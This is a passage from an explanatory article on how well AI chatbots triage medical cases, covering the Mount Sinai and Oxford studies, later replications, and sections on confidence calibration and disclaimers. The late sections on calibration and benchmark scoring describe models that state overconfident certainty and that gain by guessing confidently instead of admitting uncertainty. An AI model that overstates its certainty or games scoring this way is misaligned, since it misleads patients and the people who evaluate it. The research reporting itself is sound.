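One reviewer doubted that vignettes written by clinicians resembled what consumers type, and thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. Another noted that the main result relied on very few emergency vignettes. After the revision, that reviewer added that the 960 tests were not really separate, since the variants had little effect on the product's answers.

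The researchers replied that error rates in real use were probably higher, because their vignettes were complete and clearly written. That is plausible for users who leave out important symptoms. But in an ordinary conversation the assistant could ask about those symptoms, and the prompt did not allow it to do so.

Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, reports that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence that ChatGPT Health would have handled the asthma attack better in an ordinary conversation.

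### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the error came from the test itself. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google directly.

They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time under the exam-style prompt and 70.1% of the time when they could answer patient-style messages freely. The gap was much wider in one asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter but in all 25 when it answered in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs either way. An early version of the paper, which contained only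 this experiment, concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

The researchers then ran the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes through six models, without the 16 variants, and the result pointed the other way. This time they kept the medical facts the same in every format:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
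|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

When the messages were written the way patients write, prose answers now scored worse than letter answers, especially on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors. Their first experiment had changed several things at once, and its diabetic patient was much more obviously ill than the one in Mount Sinai's test.

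Every prose answer counted as under-triage in the 50% row was scored "within 24–48 hours", although it advised same-day care. For the diabetic patient without laboratory results, the typical answer advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or she couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", and the two language models that scored the answers had instructions to ignore conditions and score only the main recommendation, so they chose the less urgent level. A physician who reviewed two of these answers rated both as safe.

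The experiment doesn't show that the whole difference is a scoring artefact. When the models had to answer the same message about the diabetic patient with a letter, they chose the emergency department every time. "Be seen today" might lead her to book a late-afternoon appointment, whereas "Go to the ER now" would not. The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

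In about 60% of the prose answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% of the answers included at least one question for her. A single-message test scores the opening of a conversation as if it were the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted replies, so that a model can receive answers to its questions before giving its final advice. This would measure the software more fairly, but only trials with real users can establish whether people answer the questions well and act on the conditions in the advice.

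### What the replication leaves standing

The replication tested other models, so it does not refute Mount Sinai's findings about ChatGPT Health. The replication's 17% is also not directly comparable with Mount Sinai's 52%, which includes all 16 variants. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four basic emergency vignettes, which contained no reassurance or other changes.

The asthma result is the most robust. Without objective data, most answers in every format recommended less than emergency care. But the reviewing physician disagreed with the emergency label, so the result could reflect either a weakness that many models share or a standard that is too strict. More cases, labelled by more physicians, would help decide between these explanations.

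The effect of reassurance also deserves more attention than the borderline cases suggest. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original prompts for the diabetic patient without laboratory results. It recommended emergency care in all eight runs without reassurance from a companion, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. A model that passes a test on a case without reassurance may therefore fail the same case when a companion says it's probably nothing.

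The replication did not test the crisis banner. The original test's finding about the banner doesn't depend on anyone's scoring, since the banner either appears or it doesn't, but it describes the product as it was in January 2026.

### From 33 answers to a headline

All 33 under-triaged answers advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and the 52% under-triage rate was a share of answers, not of scenarios. The subtitle of You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* misstates both points: "Of clinical scenarios requiring the ER, over 50% were told to stay home".

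Mount Sinai's press release mentions the good results on textbook emergencies but omits that the main figure comes from two scenarios. It also says that about 40 million people a day were using "the tool". That is the number of people who ask ChatGPT health questions, as Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) correctly reports. ChatGPT Health itself still had a waitlist in January.

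As with the 30% chance of rain, it is easy to mistake what the 52% is a share of, and to take it for the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss one's own emergency. A clearer summary would be:

ChatGPT Health advised a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 runs of two emergency cases. Of those 33 runs, 28 were of the same case, an asthma attack. ChatGPT Health advised going to the emergency department in all 128 runs of four textbook emergencies.

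This is too long for a headline, but it would fit in the first paragraph of a press release. A short headline could be "ChatGPT Health often underrated an asthma attack in a test".

### Newer models and newer tests

OpenAI reports large improvements since the study. In its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers that other physicians had written without AI but with unlimited time and internet access. Across 3,500 responses, the reviewers rated the model's answers higher and found that it missed fewer warning signs and referrals. This evidence is relevant to urgency, but OpenAI designed the comparison, which did not repeat the Mount Sinai test.

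OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses flagged by its automatic monitors for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers cannot tell whether this was a fall from 10% to about 3% or from 0.1% to about 0.03%. Fewer factual errors would not necessarily fix the triage, since some of the answers that under-triaged ketoacidosis had the diagnosis right.

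Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report less reassuring results from NOHARM, an independent benchmark of 100 clinical cases that a panel of 29 physicians helped to assess. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures don't measure how many users come to harm, because users may ignore bad advice or see a doctor anyway. The benchmark also covers medical advice more broadly than triage.

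A company can change its assistant's triage by changing only the instructions it gives the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs treatment. In a single run with this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%. Consumer products usually add instructions, so a test of the underlying model may not predict how the product behaves.

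*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of answering in prose. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%, although the algorithm could be wrong too.

The models did better at the narrower task of recognising emergencies early, with an AUC of up to 0.87. For about half of users, the best model could decide from a few initial answers whether they had an emergency, with a 5% error margin. The rest would need more questions. Because these models output probabilities, researchers can check their calibration directly, and a company can choose its threshold openly.

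## When people use the assistant: the Oxford randomised trial

In the triage tests of ChatGPT Health and its rivals, researchers typed in the cases and scored the replies, so no patient had to describe symptoms or act on advice. In a randomised trial from the University of Oxford, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, members of the public used chatbots themselves. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found that chatbots on their own could identify the likely conditions almost every time, but that people who used them did worse at this than people who looked things up as usual, and were no better at choosing the right level of care.

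### Ten scenarios and four groups

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, until every group had produced 600 responses.

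The conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

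Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. The five options, from least to most urgent, were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest, and the researchers combined their lists.

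Participants got credit for naming one condition from the doctors' list, even if their other suggestions were wrong. The scoring was stricter for the course of action, where only the exact level of care counted. Someone who called an ambulance when A&E was the right answer got no credit for that choice, although it was safe.

### The models alone and with users

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

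| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

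On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, which the paper's abstract understates by describing them as "no better than the control group" on both questions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The rate was below 34.5% in every chatbot group, so the control group's rate was at most 48%. Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly on the course of action, although with 600 responses per group the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction. All four groups tended to choose too little care rather than too much.

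The models alone outscored the people using them by about 60 percentage points on identifying conditions and by at least 12 on choosing a course of action. Some of the 60-point gap may be due to the scoring. One correct condition was enough, so a model that listed many had a better chance than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The 12-point gap is probably the better measure of how much worse people's decisions were than the models'.

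The models' own answers were also often wrong. Participants who copied them exactly would still have chosen the wrong level of care 44% of the time. In Kopka and colleagues' review of earlier studies, language models scored between 57.8% and 76.0% on triage, but matching the exact answer is harder on a scale with more levels.

Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for better diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*). The trial supports this advice more strongly for diagnosis, where the control group did better, than for triage, where people without a chatbot chose the wrong level of care about as often as those with one.

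### Where the right answer got lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. This means about 26 of the 60 points were lost because no relevant condition came up, and at least 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, though seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model's likely answers. One participant seems to have deliberately held back details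 to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a single term in the user's message that was not central to the scenario, "Saudi Arabia" in one case and "pre-eclampsia" in the other. In two other conversations, the model's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions when the participant gave more details. One conversation included an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

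When the models did suggest conditions, participants had trouble choosing between them, which is unsurprising because they needed help with that choice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points.

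The German trial of Ada and ChatGPT also suggests that incomplete messages are only part of the problem, since ChatGPT's advice did not improve decisions overall even though the researchers had entered the symptoms themselves. The advice mostly made people more cautious, which helps only if the case is serious. Kopka and colleagues found that the share of correct decisions rose from 68.2% to 90.9% in emergencies, although this was not statistically significant, and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% in cases that needed only self-care.

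### Two messages about a headache

In the most widely reported example from the Oxford trial, two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces their messages. One participant described "a terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark, quiet room. This advice "might kill the patient", according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The other participant reported similar symptoms but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care.

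Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden, extremely severe headache is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding.

The first answer was still unsafe, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o could also have asked whether the headache had started suddenly. The participant would have known that it had, because the scenario included this detail.

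### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Companies often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of such questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But these scores poorly predicted how well people did when they used the same model for the same condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

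An exam question gives the model all the facts it needs, in medical language, and ends when the model picks an option. It can't show whether the model would detect that an important symptom is missing, or whether a layperson would understand the answer and act on it. Chance may also have hidden some of the relationship, because there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a single question could change a model's score on those topics by 10 to 17 percentage points.

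Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models alone, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients were also much more alike than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. In scenarios where GPT-4o's simulated users did ten points better, its real users did only about three points better on average. At naming conditions, the simulated users' performance was unrelated to the real users' performance. This is probably because a language model playing a patient still has its medical knowledge.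 Even when told to ignore it, the model may mention symptoms a doctor would want to know about, which a real person might leave out.

### The comparison with contraception

The gap between a model's score alone and its score with users resembles the gap between a contraceptive's effectiveness with perfect use and with typical use. The score alone measures what the model can do when it has all the facts and nobody misreads its answer, while the score with users is closer to what someone can expect in practice. Britain's advertising regulator objected when Natural Cycles relied on its perfect-use rate to call itself "highly accurate", and a company that advertised a health chatbot by its exam results would deserve the same objection.

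Unlike a contraceptive, a chatbot has no instructions that define correct use. A couple using Natural Cycles can know whether they used a condom on every red day. Someone with a headache can't know whether they have described it completely, and a person who knew which symptoms mattered would have less need of a chatbot. Unprotected sex on a red day is user error, but it would be unfair to treat an incomplete message the same way.

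A chatbot company can also do more about the problem than Natural Cycles, which can't make a couple use a condom. The chatbot can ask when the headache began, so some of the gap that looks like typical use is a weakness in the product.

Perfect-use rates also come from people using the method, whereas the models were tested without users. The test of the new Natural Cycles algorithm on stored data is a closer equivalent to that model-only testing.

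The comparison is least accurate for the choice of care. Most Natural Cycles pregnancies resulted from what couples did rather than from days the app wrongly marked green. In the Oxford trial, the models alone were wrong about the level of care in about 44 of 100 cases, and people using them were wrong in at least 56. If users also got most of the models' wrong cases wrong, better communication alone would have prevented only a minority of the users' errors.

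Users can also score higher than the model does alone, because they can sometimes correct its mistakes. In one transcript, Llama 3 misread the first description of a kidney stone, but the participant brought the conversation back to the right subject.

### Playing a patient

The participants were not ill, received £2.25 for taking part, and had little to lose by choosing badly. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully and read the reply twice, or might be too frightened to do either.

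Role-play also changes what people can tell the chatbot. If it asks about something the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after eating, the participant has to guess or ignore the question, while a real patient might know the answer. But the scenarios also made the task easier, because doctors had already selected and described the symptoms, which people at home have to notice for themselves.

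These effects work in opposite directions, so the gap could be larger or smaller among people who are really ill. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting patients at risk, and they propose more realistic tests once chatbots do well on the written ones. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact percentages because everyone, including the control group, was playing a patient.

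A repeat of the trial would also need to account for changes in search engines. AI summaries of search results were in limited use in 2024, and a control group searching the web today might see far more of them.

### Newer assistants and real symptoms

The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which have long been superseded. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP on the Oxford team argues that triage studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. But tests without users, such as the one of ChatGPT Health, can't show whether people now get more of the benefit of a model's medical knowledge.

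Several newer studies did involve people with their own health concerns. Google's researchers ran or co-ran the main ones, and the results are mostly favourable.

The largest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot gets better results by interviewing the user. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions, two using the standard list that doctors learn and two using questions the model chose. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average. The two versions using the doctors' list included the correct diagnosis among their top five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two using the model's own questions, a difference that could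 be due to chance.

This is good evidence that part of the Oxford gap comes from how chatbots conduct conversations, and that companies can reduce it. It doesn't show that people made better decisions, because the study scored the assistant's list and not what users did next. The "correct" diagnoses were the ones participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 people, or 9%, reported one. The assistant also beat clinicians who read the same transcripts, but those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

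*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a Boston clinic who chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. With only 100 conversations, the true rate at which a doctor would need to intervene could still be as high as about 3%.

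The 90% may be somewhat too high. The patients' doctors received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which may have made them more likely to choose one from it. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later, which would correct some of these cases but not all. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and every patient already had an appointment, so nobody had to decide whether to seek care.

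Other studies measured what users thought of the conversation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask for more context. Participants rated the version that asked for context as more helpful and better tailored. In interviews for the same project, people valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several messages. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study Google offered to 5,960 American adults, people who used a structured assistant more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment than people who used a minimally prompted chatbot. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe.

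Favourable ratings don't show that people were better informed. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o users were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, but more likely to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed where assistants interview their users, because those assistants get more of the facts they need. It is unclear whether it has narrowed at the later stage, where the Oxford participants lost at least 34 points. None of the Google studies tested whether people chose the right level of care more often with the assistant than without it.

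A large Chinese trial should help to answer this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a study in which 6,360 adults each read one of 48 vignettes and chose likely causes and a level of care. They then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The registration lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The researchers dropped search-engine users who finished in under three minutes and chatbot users who finished in under six. The people left in the chatbot group may therefore have been more careful, which could complicate the comparison.

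## How well assistants know and say how sure they are

Participants in the Oxford trial had trouble choosing between a chatbot's suggestions, only about a third of which were relevant. Knowing how sure the chatbot was of each one would have helped them. Researchers can estimate that confidence in several ways, but an assistant usually shows users only prose, and people who judge by it tend to overestimate how often the answers are right.

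### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short written answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Token probabilities are less useful for a paragraph of medical advice, because the same advice can be worded in many ways and a low probability may only mean that the wording was unusual.

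The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as from 0 to 100. The third is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers recommend seeing a GP, the confidence in that advice is 70%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultations, covers 27 methods: ten based on token probabilities, 13 on agreement and four on stated confidence.

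Counting how often a model's repeated answers agree multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and it measures only how consistent the model is. In the asthma case described earlier, this method would have assigned 100% confidence to Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice against emergency care when the model answered with a letter, and 100% confidence to its advice in favour of emergency care when it answered in prose.

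Consumers normally see none of these measures. A user can ask for a percentage or repeat her question in several new chats, but she has to think of doing so herself.

### Stated confidence on exam questions

The most detailed recent figures come from Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

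Their measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

An ECE of 0.06 means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by six percentage points on average. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the ECE each model would have had if its stated confidence had always been 100%.

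| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy of the six models, but its confidence ratings were hardly better calibrated than ratings of complete certainty on every question would have been. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the ranking matters less than the finding that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated.

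The average also hides differences between subjects. Mean ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so the social and preventive medicine questions may have been harder. Chance also inflates these figures, because each specialty had only 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would still have an ECE of at least about 0.02.

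Boie and colleagues write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions is "confidently wrong". That doesn't follow, because ECE also includes answers the model was too unsure about. A low ECE can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

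### Open questions

Unlike an exam question, a consumer's message may leave out the important symptom, and the reply may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. There is less evidence on calibration for these exchanges than for exam questions, and it is less favourable. In Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost as high when its triage was wrong as when it was right.

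*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured models' confidence by sampling their answers repeatedly on difficult clinical problems. The best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were even more overconfident. Those models are now old, but the study shows that good exam results don't guarantee good calibration on harder problems.

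Confidence also depends on how someone words the request. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models read descriptions of epileptic seizures and estimated where in the brain the seizures began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence by 13.75%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. None of these studies measured calibration on messages typed by worried people.

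### What later training does to calibration

An often-cited 2023 finding is that training a model to be an assistant damages its calibration. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched much less well afterwards.

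The problem has not gone away. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' answers consistent with each other, reports that language models are still often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. But it isn't inevitable. On the same exam questions, GPT-5's calibration error was half that of GPT-4o, and both are models that had gone through this later training. (These were stated numbers, so they can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 charts.)

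Developers can also train for calibration directly. A method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds. The questions were not medical. Confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions was still off by 18 percentage points on average, which matters because people ask consumer assistants about anything. For medical images, such as photographs of rashes, *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found no earlier method that trained a model to give calibrated confidence.

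### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a Nature paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, that developers unintentionally reward confident guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which can add to the problem.

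Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

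The alternative is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer and give zero for no answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

This is the treatment threshold from the first section, with a benefit of one point and a harm of *L* points. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

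Suppose someone asks an assistant ten questions about drug interactions. It has a 95% chance of being right on five of them, 70% on three and 30% on two. Its expected scores are:

| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.45 | 4.90 | −0.20 |
| The eight it is surer of | 6.85 | 5.70 | 3.40 |
| Only the five it is surest of | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

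Without a penalty, the assistant scores best by answering every question, including the two it will probably get wrong. With a three-point penalty, it scores best by answering only five. The best policy changes only because of the scoring, since the assistant knows the same amount in every row.

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested four models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two versions disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a company focused on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score, with or without a penalty. The models were also overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the stated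 penalty was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by not answering at all.

In medicine, though, not answering is rarely neutral. A man with chest pain who is told "I don't know" may stay home, as he might if falsely reassured. An uncertain assistant should send him to hospital, so fair scoring would penalise a missed emergency far more than a needless visit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and withheld is a simplification, and that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be.

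An uncertain assistant can also ask a question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should be a main target of training and that measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) miss a model's decisions to gather evidence, check a result or seek help. An assistant that asks about fever before advising on a pain in the side is deciding to gather evidence, even if it never gives a percentage.

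### What people infer from the prose

Even a well-calibrated model is little use to someone who misjudges its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that answers from three language models were correct. Participants saw each question, the model's answer and usually its explanation, but not the model's own confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities.

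When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of whether the answers were right were much less well calibrated than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

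The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. This selection may exaggerate people's overconfidence, because someone used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected better. It doesn't explain why people were so poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. People also trusted answers more when the explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than when they were short (24 to 34 words). The long explanations did not help people judge which answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

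People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers did not become more accurate, however. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Unlike these participants, a patient can take a doubtful answer to a pharmacist or doctor.

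Boie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm Not Sure, But…", as evidence that expressing uncertainty reduces overreliance, the tendency to accept a model's answers too readily. Whether people then make better decisions depends on which answers the model expresses uncertainty about. If it does so equally often for right and wrong answers, people will reject good advice along with bad.

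### Disclaimers on every answer

Assistants attach medical disclaimers much less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022, but in 0.97% in 2025. For answers about medical images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The researchers recommend requiring a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the severity of the case.

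The first half of this recommendation would do little for calibration. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If all 100 carry the same warning, an answer with a warning has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without it. Suppose instead that the warning appears on 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong:

| | Answers | Wrong | Chance of being wrong |
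|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every answer | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Selective: with warning | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Selective: without warning | 75 | 5 | 7% |

With the selective warning, a user who checked every flagged answer with a pharmacist would catch 15 of the 20 errors in 25 checks. With the universal warning, she would have to check all 100 answers to catch all 20, and would probably soon stop checking.

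A new user can still learn from a standard notice that she isn't talking to a doctor, and the notice may give the company some legal protection. It doesn't have to appear in every answer to do either. The second half of the recommendation is more useful, because a warning that varies with the case can give the user information about that case.

### Saying what would change the advice

Suppose a woman describes a pain in her side but mentions no other symptoms. An assistant could end its reply in either of these ways:

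- "This is not medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional if you have concerns."
- "This is most likely a muscle strain. If you have a fever, a kidney infection becomes more likely than a strain, and you should see a doctor today."

The first would fit any message, while the second identifies the missing fact that matters most and what to do about it. A fever raised the probability of a kidney infection from 5% to 56% in the invented symptom-checker figures used earlier. The woman can check her temperature, whereas "I'm 80% sure it's a strain" alone would give her nothing to check.

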